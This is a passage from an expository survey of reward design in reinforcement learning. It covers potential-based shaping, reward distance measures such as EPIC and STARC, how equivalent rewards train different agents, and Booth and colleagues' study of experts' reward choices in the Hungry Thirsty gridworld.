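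Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. In the usual model, at one noise level, a person picks the better of two episodes 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the returns, not how far apart they are. Suppose the only possible episodes are worth 0, 1 and 3. Values of 0, 1 and 1.5 would produce the same answers. But a coin toss between the worst and best episodes is worth 1.5 on average under the first set of values and 0.75 under the second, so it beats a guaranteed 1 only under the first. Error-free comparisons may therefore not be enough to find the optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance.

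In a fixed environment, most of this ambiguity is harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that learning from either of the two standard kinds of noisy expert is guaranteed to recover the true ranking of all policies if the model of the expert is right. That model is never entirely right. For example, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people don't discount the future or respond to risk the way most models assume.

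The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. In the slippery corridor, a learned reward of −2.8 for reaching cell 4 and 15.2 for slipping averages 0.8 per attempt, the same as the true reward, so it fits a noisy expert's behaviour equally well. If the success rate then rises from 80% to 90%, the true average rises to 0.9, but the learned one falls to −1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly, and that the new average can be any number. The result applies when rewards depend on the next state, and it holds for rewards learned from anything that can be computed from the optimal action values, including a perfect expert's policy.

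Ambiguity also makes learned rewards hard to interpret. A program that learned a reward from a noisy expert in the corridor could return either of the two shaped rewards, one of which seems to encourage mistakes. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* proposes searching the equivalent rewards for one that is easier to understand, using a neural network as the adjustable potential.

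### Distances that ignore shaping

Researchers who test a method for learning rewards need to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that comparing the rewards' values directly can be very misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with nearly equal values that rank policies in opposite orders.

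Gleave and colleagues introduced a better distance, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first converts each reward function R to a standard form. For a step from state s to state s′ with action a, this is:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γK

M(x) is the average reward for taking a random action in state x and arriving in a random next state, and K is the average of M over all states. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′). It also changes γM(s′) − M(s) by the opposite amount plus a constant, which the change in −γK cancels. The shaped and unshaped rewards therefore have the same standard form.

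EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Scaling either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 when the standard forms are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites, and computing it doesn't require training an agent.

EPIC draws the next states in its averages at random, so it needs rewards even for impossible steps, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 3. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of start and end cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps on it. If researchers have only a sample of recorded steps, they lack many of the rewards EPIC needs.

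To measure the effect, Nyanhongo and colleagues took a constant reward in a world with eight states, shaped it with random potentials 1,000 times, and each time computed the standard form of the reward for the same step. The results should have been identical. Their standard deviation was 0 when the sample included every step, 2.84 when about 33% of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

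Their own distance, SRRD, has eight terms in its standard form instead of EPIC's four. Most are averages over steps the agent can actually take, and the additional terms cancel potentials that would otherwise be left over. An earlier distance, DARD, also favours realistic steps, but it considers only those close to the step in question. In tests that included the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than EPIC and DARD at giving small distances between rewards from the same agent and larger ones between rewards from different agents.

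EPIC and DARD do not remove S′-redistribution. In the slippery corridor, the EPIC distance between rewarding success and rewarding a slip would be above 0, even though both rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC distances to remove both kinds of change, so that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank policies the same way. They also prove that a small STARC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward when the other is the true one. Gleave and colleagues had proved a bound for EPIC, but only for optimal policies. However, the STARC distances depend on the environment's transition probabilities, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the most accurate versions require value functions, which take far more computation.

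EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward, which is correct for tasks that never end. In the corridor, however, an extra 0.2 per step changes the optimal policy. Anyone using EPIC to compare rewards for a task that ends therefore has to represent the ending as a state that always earns 0, so that the bonus doesn't apply in every state.

Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that distances between reward functions could help designers replace a sparse reward with a more informative one for the same task. A distance of 0 could confirm that the task is the same, but it could not show which reward is more informative, because these measures remove shaping before comparing rewards. The original corridor reward, the version that penalizes every wrong move and the version that rewards every wrong move are all at EPIC distance 0 from one another.

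## Why can equivalent rewards produce different agents?

Theorems about equivalent rewards compare policies by their returns, regardless of how an agent learns them. But training stops when time or money runs out, and the agent keeps whatever policy it has reached by then. Hounwanou and colleagues therefore separate whether an agent converges to the right policy from whether it learns faster. Their proof about language-model potentials answers the question of convergence, and they leave the question of speed to later experiments.

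### Two learners in the corridor

Suppose a Q-learning agent enters the corridor with every estimate at zero. It always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties with a coin toss. Under the original reward, it therefore moves at random until it first enters cell 4, which takes 20 steps on average.

With the shaped reward whose potential is each cell's optimal value, every move right earns 0 and every move left earns slightly less than 0. The first time the agent moves left from a cell, its estimate for that move falls below zero, while its estimate for moving right stays at zero. It therefore moves left from each cell at most once, and even with the worst luck it reaches cell 4 within 11 steps.

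With the negative of that potential, moving left in cell 0 earns 0.073. If the agent's first move is left, its estimate for left rises above zero, so it keeps moving left. The estimate climbs towards 0.729, which is the correct return for standing still under this reward. The agent never walks to cell 4, which would return 1.458.

Most learners also try random actions now and then, so they eventually escape. But if the agent acts at random on 10% of steps and its estimates favour left in every cell, it has only a 5% chance of moving right on each step and needs about 153,000 steps on average to reach cell 4.

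### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the two shaped rewards have such different effects. Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the target minus the current estimate. With shaping, the error can be written in two ways:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

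= r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The second line is the error of a learner that receives no shaping but whose estimates are all higher by the potential. If that learner starts with these higher estimates and has the same experiences as the shaped learner, it makes the same corrections at every step. The potential adds the same amount to the estimate of every action in a state, so the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual selection rules.

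Shaping the corridor with the optimal values is therefore the same as starting with estimates of 0.729 for both moves in cell 0, 0.81 for both in cell 1, and so on. These estimates are correct for moving right and too high for moving left, so the agent discovers each mistake after one try. Using the negative potential is the same as starting with estimates of −0.729 in cell 0. Standing still then turns out better than estimated, so the agent keeps doing it.

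High starting estimates usually make an agent explore, because trying an action lowers its estimate and makes the untried ones look better by comparison. Low estimates have the opposite effect. Wiewiora notes that an agent with estimates below the true values may need exponential time to find a goal, whereas optimistic estimates make the time polynomial if the environment isn't random. Koenig and Simmons had already proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996) that a designer can avoid exponential time either by changing the starting estimates or by penalizing every action.

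In the corridor, these two remedies are the same. The penalty of 1 per move equals 9 times the sparse reward, shaped with a potential of 10. An agent that starts with every estimate at zero and learns from the penalty therefore behaves exactly like one that starts with every estimate at 10 and learns from a reward of 9 for entering cell 4. No cell is worth more than 9 under that reward, so the second agent starts out optimistic about every cell.

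### Matching the reward to the learner

A reward that helps one learner can trap another because shaping and starting estimates add together. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for the first update. If every estimate starts at the same number Q₀, an action's estimate rises when its reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls when its reward is below it.

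If the estimates in the corridor start at −1, the threshold is −0.1. Under the helpful shaped reward, moving left from cell 0 earns −0.073, which is above the threshold, so the estimate for that move rises. An agent that tries left first and never explores will stay in cell 0 forever, even though this reward penalizes every wrong move and no correct one. If the estimates start at 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the estimates fall even for correct moves. The agent then has to try every action many times.

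Müller and Kudenko tested this with Q-learning agents that had to cross a square grid in at most 250 steps. One reward gave 1 for reaching the goal, and another gave −1 for every step. The same policy was optimal under both. Müller and Kudenko then added a potential based on the exact distance to the goal and shifted it by a constant in every cell except where an episode ended. The shift changes neither the ranking of policies nor the potential's ranking of cells.

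With the sparse reward and starting estimates of −1, 0 or 1, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting estimate. For a starting estimate of 1, the matching shift adds just 0.05 to the reward for an ordinary step.

With the penalty, the matching shift lowers the potential by about 20, so ending an episode anywhere earns about 20 extra reward. Some of the five runs learned very quickly. Others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out and did not learn the task in the time available.

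The shift also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts that Müller and Kudenko tried. The rule is only a rough guide for networks because they have no single starting estimate. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding by Dann and colleagues, that the learning speed of agents that explore at random depends on how optimistic their starting estimates are compared with the potential.

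### How far ahead the agent looks

More experience can correct a bad starting estimate, but not every limitation. Suppose an agent knows the corridor perfectly but adds up rewards only a fixed number of steps ahead and breaks ties by tossing a coin. The table shows what it does under three rewards that rank all policies the same way.

| Steps ahead | Original reward | Φ = optimal value | Φ = minus the optimal value |
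|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wanders until it reaches cell 3, then finishes | Walks straight to cell 4 | Never leaves cell 0 |
| 2 | Wanders until it reaches cell 2, then finishes | Walks straight to cell 4 | Never gets past cell 1 |
| 3 | Wanders until it reaches cell 1, then finishes | Walks straight to cell 4 | Wanders until it reaches cell 1, then finishes |
| 4 | Walks straight to cell 4 | Walks straight to cell 4 | Walks straight to cell 4 |

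Shaping terms cancel only if the agent keeps adding up rewards along its path. An agent that looks only two steps ahead still counts the potential of the last cell it considers, which the next step would have subtracted. Under the negative potential, cell 0 is the most attractive place for the lookahead to end. An agent that looks four steps ahead can see the goal from any cell, so the three rewards have the same effect.

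### How much there is to explore

In a large environment, an agent can spend most of its training exploring places that don't matter. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse how much of this exploration an agent can avoid with good guidance. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze. If it knows nothing about the goal, it has to explore nearly all of the maze, but good guidance lets it ignore the half without the goal.

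The method builds on UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The designer supplies a rough guess of each state's optimal value, and the true value must be at most β times the guess. The method caps its value estimates at this limit and gives smaller bonuses where the guesses are low.

For example, suppose the guesses for the left half of the maze are at most 0.3 and β is 2. Nothing on the left can then be worth more than 0.6. Once the agent knows it can get 0.8 on the right, it has no reason to explore the left. If the guesses are less reliable and β has to be 3, the limit is 0.9, and the agent can't rule out the left half.

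Gupta, Zhai and colleagues measure regret, the total return that the agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. They prove an upper bound on regret that has two parts. The first grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The second grows with the square root of that number, like the usual bound for UCBVI, but counts only the states that the guesses could not rule out. After a million episodes, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so in the long run the number of remaining states matters most.

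The theorem assumes that the algorithm uses the guesses directly in its caps and bonuses. It doesn't guarantee that an ordinary learner will save as much if the designer turns the same guesses into a potential and adds it to the reward.

Extra rewards can also lead agents to explore the wrong places. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that become fixated on a television screen showing noise. They model learning as a decision problem in which the agent's knowledge is part of the state, so an action can be valuable for the information it provides as well as for its effect on the environment.

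### Whole returns, scale and neural networks

Shaping affects plain policy-gradient methods differently because they keep no value estimates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Shaping lowers the return that follows each action by the potential of the state where the agent acted. This amount doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so its effects on the updates average out over many episodes.

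Suppose an episode in the corridor times out before the agent reaches cell 4, and the potential is the optimal value. Every action the agent took in cell 1, left or right, then has a return of −0.81, because later shaping terms cancel the immediate difference between the two directions. The penalties that guide a Q-learner therefore don't help a policy-gradient learner that uses only these returns to choose a direction. Many practical policy-gradient methods also learn value estimates, which shaping can affect.

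Gupta, Chandak and colleagues also distinguish dense rewards from informative ones. A reward of −1 at every step is dense but doesn't indicate the direction of the goal. It can still help an agent whose value estimates start at zero, because it encourages the agent to try new actions.

Even the scale of a reward can matter. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but in a plain policy-gradient method it has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 100. It can also change how much the agent explores. Many agents choose actions with a rule called softmax, which sets each action's probability according to the differences between the actions' estimated values. In cell 0, the correct estimates are 0.729 for right and 0.656 for left, and a standard softmax agent using them moves right 52% of the time. With all rewards multiplied by 100, it moves right 99.9%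 of the time. This is useful if the estimates are correct, but they are often wrong early in training.

A neural network also has to fit the values that a reward produces. Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal*, isolated this difficulty by calculating the exact optimal values for a fruit-collecting task and training a deep network to reproduce them, without trial and error. Some objectives were easier to learn by several orders of magnitude, depending partly on the discount factor and on how the researchers divided the task into subtasks. This isn't a clean comparison of equivalent rewards, because changing the discount factor can also change the task. But shaping also changes the values a network has to fit. In the corridor, the optimal values are zero everywhere under the helpful potential and double the original values under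 its negative.

### The best reward for a limited agent

A designer who only wants the trained agent to perform well doesn't have to choose among equivalent rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search. The designer has a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole history h. The optimal reward is then

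r* = the candidate r with the highest expected F(h)

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. The history includes the mistakes the agent makes while learning, so a reward that teaches quickly can beat one that states the designer's goal exactly. Sorg later called this search the optimal reward problem.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards in the world with food and water, where each agent lived for 75,000 steps and fitness counted only the steps without hunger. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst while the agent was hungry. Fitness fell quickly as this penalty moved above or below 0.04, its value in the best reward. Some rewards made water too valuable, so agents drank far more often but had low fitness.

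The experiment also included equivalent rewards. Some candidates gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, while others could use any two numbers for these cases. Without episodes that end, these rewards differ only in scale and an added constant, so they all define the same task as long as not being hungry earns more. Yet the best positive-or-zero reward did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because it had no negative values. The agent's starting estimates were close to zero, so they were optimistic, and encouraged exploration, only if ordinary steps earned negative rewards.

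*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) examined how the best reward depends on an agent's limits. A simulated bird searched for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three cells long. It could see the worm and learned how its moves worked, but it planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm. An alternative reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current cell, which led it to search systematically when the worm was farther away than it could plan.

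The researchers chose the best weights for the two parts separately for each planning depth, then tested the agents for 200,000 steps, averaging over 200 trials. An agent that didn't plan at all moved at random under either reward. At depths of 8 steps or more, the agent could always plan a path to the worm, and the designer's reward was optimal. At depths in between, the alternative reward was much better. In some cases, it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

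To find such a reward, Singh and colleagues had to simulate many complete lifetimes for each candidate. The reward they found suits one kind of agent, so a designer who later improved the bird's planner would have to search again or go back to the original reward.

### The timing of rewards

*When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models of Cognition* (Janssen and Gray, 2012) examines three choices that psychologists make when they use reinforcement learning to model how people learn a task. They can give the reward at the end of a trial or after each subtask. They can base it on speed or accuracy, and they can make its size all-or-nothing, graded in categories or continuous.

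The task involved some combination of 36 state–action pairs, and every intermediate state represented partial progress. Different reward choices led to very different learning paths and outcomes, and the timing of the reward had the strongest effect. Rewarding accuracy instead of speed changes the task, so differences between those models aren't surprising. Timing is more relevant to equivalence because a designer can change it without changing the total reward. For example, if there is no discounting and every trial completes three subtasks, rewarding each subtask as it is completed gives the same total as rewarding all three at the end, but the learner gets the information at different times.

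### Robots trained with a guarantee

The largest comparison comes from *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025). They trained agents on 29 simulated robot tasks, including walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects with two hands. Each task had a simple task reward, such as distance covered or 1 for success, and a heuristic reward, which was dense and carefully designed by experts to guide learning. All the agents used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. They ran each method five times per task.

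The researchers scored every agent on the task reward alone, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained only on the heuristic gets 1. The table gives the average of the middle half of the runs and the chance that a method beats heuristic-only training.

| Training method | Score | Chance of beating the heuristic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 | 17% |
| Task reward with potential-based shaping | 0.02 | 12% |
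| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 | 50% |
| Task reward plus heuristic | 0.84 | 37% |
| HuRL (changes the heuristic's weight during training) | 0.70 | 26% |
| EIPO (must do at least as well as task-only training) | 0.27 | 29% |
| HEPO (must do at least as well as heuristic-only training) | 1.13 | 62% |

In theory, the first two methods have the same optimal policies. Optimizing only the heuristic may not lead to those policies, but in practice it did far better than both. Lee and colleagues conclude that preserving the optimal policy is the wrong aim when training data are limited.

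The result is weaker evidence against shaping in general. The potential in this experiment was the heuristic reward for the current step, which isn't designed to estimate future return. That reward can also depend on the agent's action, and when it does, the shaping theorem doesn't apply. Since shaping terms cancel over an episode, the agent's total return no longer reflected most of the experts' guidance. A different potential might have worked much better, but designers would have to find a good one for each task.

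HEPO, the researchers' own method, keeps the heuristic but adds a constraint. It trains two policies at once. One learns only from the heuristic, and the other learns from both rewards and must do at least as well on the task. At each step, the second policy receives

(1 + α) × task reward + heuristic reward

where α is a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the second policy falls behind on the task and falls when it gets ahead. Each policy collects half the data, and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training.

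EIPO uses a similar constraint but compares its agent with one trained only on the task reward, which is a low standard when an agent learns so little from the task reward alone. In a separate test on three tasks, HEPO also did notably worse when it used the same comparison.

Lee and colleagues then asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise their rewards. On the same scale, where 1 is the result with the experts' reward, training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44 and HEPO scored 0.94. Potential-based shaping scored no higher than 0.01 with any of the 12 rewards. HEPO beat heuristic-only training with nine of the rewards, but not with the other three. Two students had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

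HEPO has no guarantee of reaching the optimal policy. Its constraint only compares it with another agent that may also be poor.

### Would enough training remove the difference?

One could object that these agents differ only in how fast they learn. Q-learning with a table of estimates converges to the optimal policy from any starting point if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. With unlimited training, the shaped corridors would therefore produce the same agent.

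This is correct, but training can take impractically long. An agent that favours the wrong direction in every cell and acts at random on 10% of steps needs about 153,000 steps to cross five cells and about 380 billion to cross ten.

The objection also holds only if the agent lacks nothing but experience. The agent that looks two steps ahead already knows everything about the corridor, but under the negative potential it still never gets past cell 1. Sorg and colleagues found a similar limit in a second experiment, although its rewards were not equivalent. The bird could now plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see the worm only when they were in the same cell, and it didn't remember which places it had just checked. The table converts their average results into worms eaten in 200,000 steps.

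| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | About 2 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | About 23,100 |

The grid has only nine cells, so a shortage of experience probably doesn't explain the second row. The best reward again encouraged actions that the bird had not taken recently, which partly made up for its lack of memory. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

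Lee and colleagues compared methods on the robot tasks after a fixed amount of training, so their results don't show whether the agents with potential-based shaping would have caught up if trained for longer.

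## How well do experts choose rewards, and how much depends on the choice?

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had refined their most recent reward this way. Eighteen judged the reward by watching the trained agent. Only two used it to score example trajectories, which doesn't require training an agent.

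Thirteen of the 24 practitioners had changed the reward because the agent's performance had stalled. Such a change may help that agent without making the reward a better description of the task, and the new reward may work badly for other learners. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written, so a reward tuned for one algorithm can easily end up being used with another.

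The formal definition compares two rewards in different learning contexts, where a context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents that learn from reward r in the contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfitted to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where D is the wider range of contexts. Overfitting matters for research as well as for applications. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm to see whether the component helps. If performance drops, the reason may only be that the reward no longer fits.

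### Thousands of rewards for one small grid

Booth and colleagues measured overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, the small world with food and water. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, and walls block some moves. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, so it has to keep eating and go back to the water whenever it becomes thirsty. A reward for this world consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric, written as a reward in that order, is (0, 0, 1, 1).

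The researchers built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1. They removed those that gave at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for either state without hunger, which left 5,196. Under the removed rewards, the best plan is to stand at the water and drink. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each remaining reward in each setting, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, and counted the steps without hunger throughout training. Even a perfect agent would score far below the maximum of 400,000, because it has to keep fetching water.

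Training neural networks takes much longer, so to compare algorithms they used only 107 rewards, all written by experts in the human study described below. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes with Q-learning, DDQN (a version of Q-learning with neural networks) and two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. The table shows how well the rankings of the rewards matched between settings.

| Rewards | Settings compared | Rank correlation |
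|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

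A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on which reward is better in about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Only PPO and A2C, which are similar methods, agree noticeably more often. The plain task metric was the best of the 107 rewards for both.

Not all of this disagreement is overfitting, since different values of the discount factor γ may pose different tasks. For example, agents trained with the reward (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5) averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger when γ was 0.99 and about 10,000 when it was 0.5. Under this reward, a hungry agent loses slightly more per step after drinking than before. When γ is 0.5, food five steps away keeps only 3% of its value, so drinking may not be worth the loss.

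Chance also lowers the correlations, since ten runs don't rank similar rewards reliably. Booth and colleagues retested some of the best rewards 1,000 times each. With a γ of 0.8, the reward that had come first in the original search at that setting averaged about 88,000. The reward that had come first with a γ of 0.99 averaged about 107,000 when retested at 0.8, so it should have come first there too.

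But the largest differences persisted in the retests. With the reward (−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), agents averaged about 78,000 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 28,000 at 0.25. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so this difference comes entirely from learning.

The most extreme difference between algorithms occurred with the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1). DDQN agents that learned from it spent an average of 232,055 of their million training steps without hunger, and A2C agents spent 107. The researchers had picked this case because it was extreme, so a repeat would probably give a smaller gap. In 30 further runs, DDQN agents averaged about 139,000 steps and A2C agents about 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

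### Which comparisons involve equivalent rewards

The gap between 232,055 and 107 is between two algorithms with the same reward, so it can't show that equivalent rewards train different agents. The rankings of the 5,196 rewards can't show this either, because the researchers had screened the rewards only for one obvious error, and many of them define different tasks.

The 107 expert rewards are closer to what we need. They all make the right policy optimal when the food and water are in adjacent corners, but which of them trained the best agents depended heavily on the algorithm. However, some make the wrong policy optimal when the food and water are further apart, and the rewards can differ in how they rank the other policies.

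The retests contain a cleaner comparison, although Booth and colleagues don't single it out. The rewards (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1) both depend only on hunger. Doubling the numbers in the first and subtracting 0.9 gives the second, and because every episode lasts 200 steps, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Over 1,000 runs with each reward, using the same Q-learning algorithm, discount factor (γ = 0.99) and learning rate, agents averaged about 98,000 steps without hunger with one reward and 18,000 with the other.

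The likely cause is that starting estimates near zero are much too optimistic for a reward of −1 per hungry step. When γ is 0.99, an endless run of hungry steps adds up to −100. When γ is 0.5, the same penalties add up to only −2, and in that setting this reward was among the three best in the original search.

### Thirty experts and an hour each

For the human study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people at four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The ten with the best agents would earn a $10 bonus.

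The instructions were to teach the agent to eat as much as possible. A notebook plotted the task metric and the return on the participant's own reward, and mapped where the agent spent its time. The food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the remaining 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

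The researchers tested whether a reward was valid by computing its optimal policy directly, using full knowledge of the grid and the participant's discount factor. They then checked whether this policy kept the agent fed as often as the best policy for the task metric. A participant could therefore fail only because of what they specified, not because an agent learned badly.

| Grid | Valid in the easiest layouts | Valid in the hardest layouts |
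|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

More than half of the experts therefore submitted a reward that specified the wrong task in at least some layouts. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, so many of them probably saw only a few of the 12 possible layouts and were unlikely to notice failures in the others.

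They could have avoided the problem by rewarding the agent for each step without hunger. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped theirs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) found the same habit in a study with the game Lunar Lander, where 10 of 11 participants chose dense rewards over sparse ones.

### The reward for drinking forever

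Recordings of the participants suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most of the experts (83%) rated how good each of the four situations was and used the ratings as rewards. One of them, P25, thought being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave them 1 and −1. P25 also thought thirst was worse than hunger, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35.

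These values are sensible as ratings, since an agent that isn't thirsty is ready to eat. But the agent maximizes the total reward, and it can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking. To see whether eating yields more reward, suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the 4 × 4 grid, and the agent has already reached it without becoming thirsty.

Thirst arrives with probability 0.1 per step, so the agent eats for an average of nine steps, earning 1 on each. On the step when thirst arrives, it has just eaten and gets −0.35. It then walks nine steps back to the water, hungry and thirsty, and gets −1 on each. The total is 9 − 0.35 − 9 = −0.35 over 19 steps. Drinking for those 19 steps would have earned it 5.7.

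The walk to the food makes eating even less attractive, because the agent becomes thirsty on the way 61% of the time and has to turn back. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. The table shows the same calculation for the shortest distance (three steps) and for another participant, P23, whose reward was (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1).

| Reward | Distance to the food | Eat until thirsty, then walk back | Drink for the same number of steps |
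|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 9 steps | −0.35 | 5.7 |
| P25 | 3 steps | 5.65 | 3.9 |
| P23 | 9 steps | 9.05 | 9.5 |
| P23 | 3 steps | 9.35 | 6.5 |

P23's reward is valid when the food is close and narrowly fails when it is far away. P25's is barely valid even at the short distance, because the risk of thirst on the way to the food cancels most of the advantage. Neither failure can be seen from the four numbers alone, because a reward's validity also depends on how long the agent spends in each situation.

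Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. Yet P23's own reward function gives 0.5 for that state. Knowing about the problem therefore isn't always enough to avoid it, and a designer may have to add up the rewards for each layout.

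About half of the participants named a specific fault at least once before changing their reward. Other choices had less reasoning behind them. After rating three of the situations, participant P28 said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

### Did the experts overfit?

Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had tried better rewards than the ones they submitted. For the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, they trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents, with standard settings, on every reward each person had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger for at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) met this definition.

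For example, P20 tried the reward (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), with which DDQN agents averaged 138,092 steps without hunger, but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). Agents trained with the submitted reward averaged 1,031.

The 68% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it sounds. By the formal definition, an overfitted reward must do better than the alternative in the context it was tuned for. The researchers didn't test this, because they set aside the participants' own algorithms and settings. Some participants may simply have chosen a poor reward. Testing several rewards with three algorithms also gives an earlier reward several chances to score higher. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

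The study also took place in one small domain, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. It's hard to say whether experts would do better or worse on real tasks. The participants had only an hour, and a professional team would test its reward more thoroughly. But real rewards have many more than four numbers, and the participants had the great advantage of being given an exact task metric. For many tasks, a metric like this is itself hard to write, and without one the researchers' test of validity would be impossible.

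Experts can also have trouble recognizing a good reward written by someone else. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between given rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often when they could also see a score for how well each reward matched a person's preferences.

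### Published rewards for driving

Knox and colleagues found many of the same habits in research on driving, a task with no agreed metric. They closely examined ten of the 19 publications they reviewed on self-driving cars, often by writing to the researchers. Eight research teams explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove well enough.

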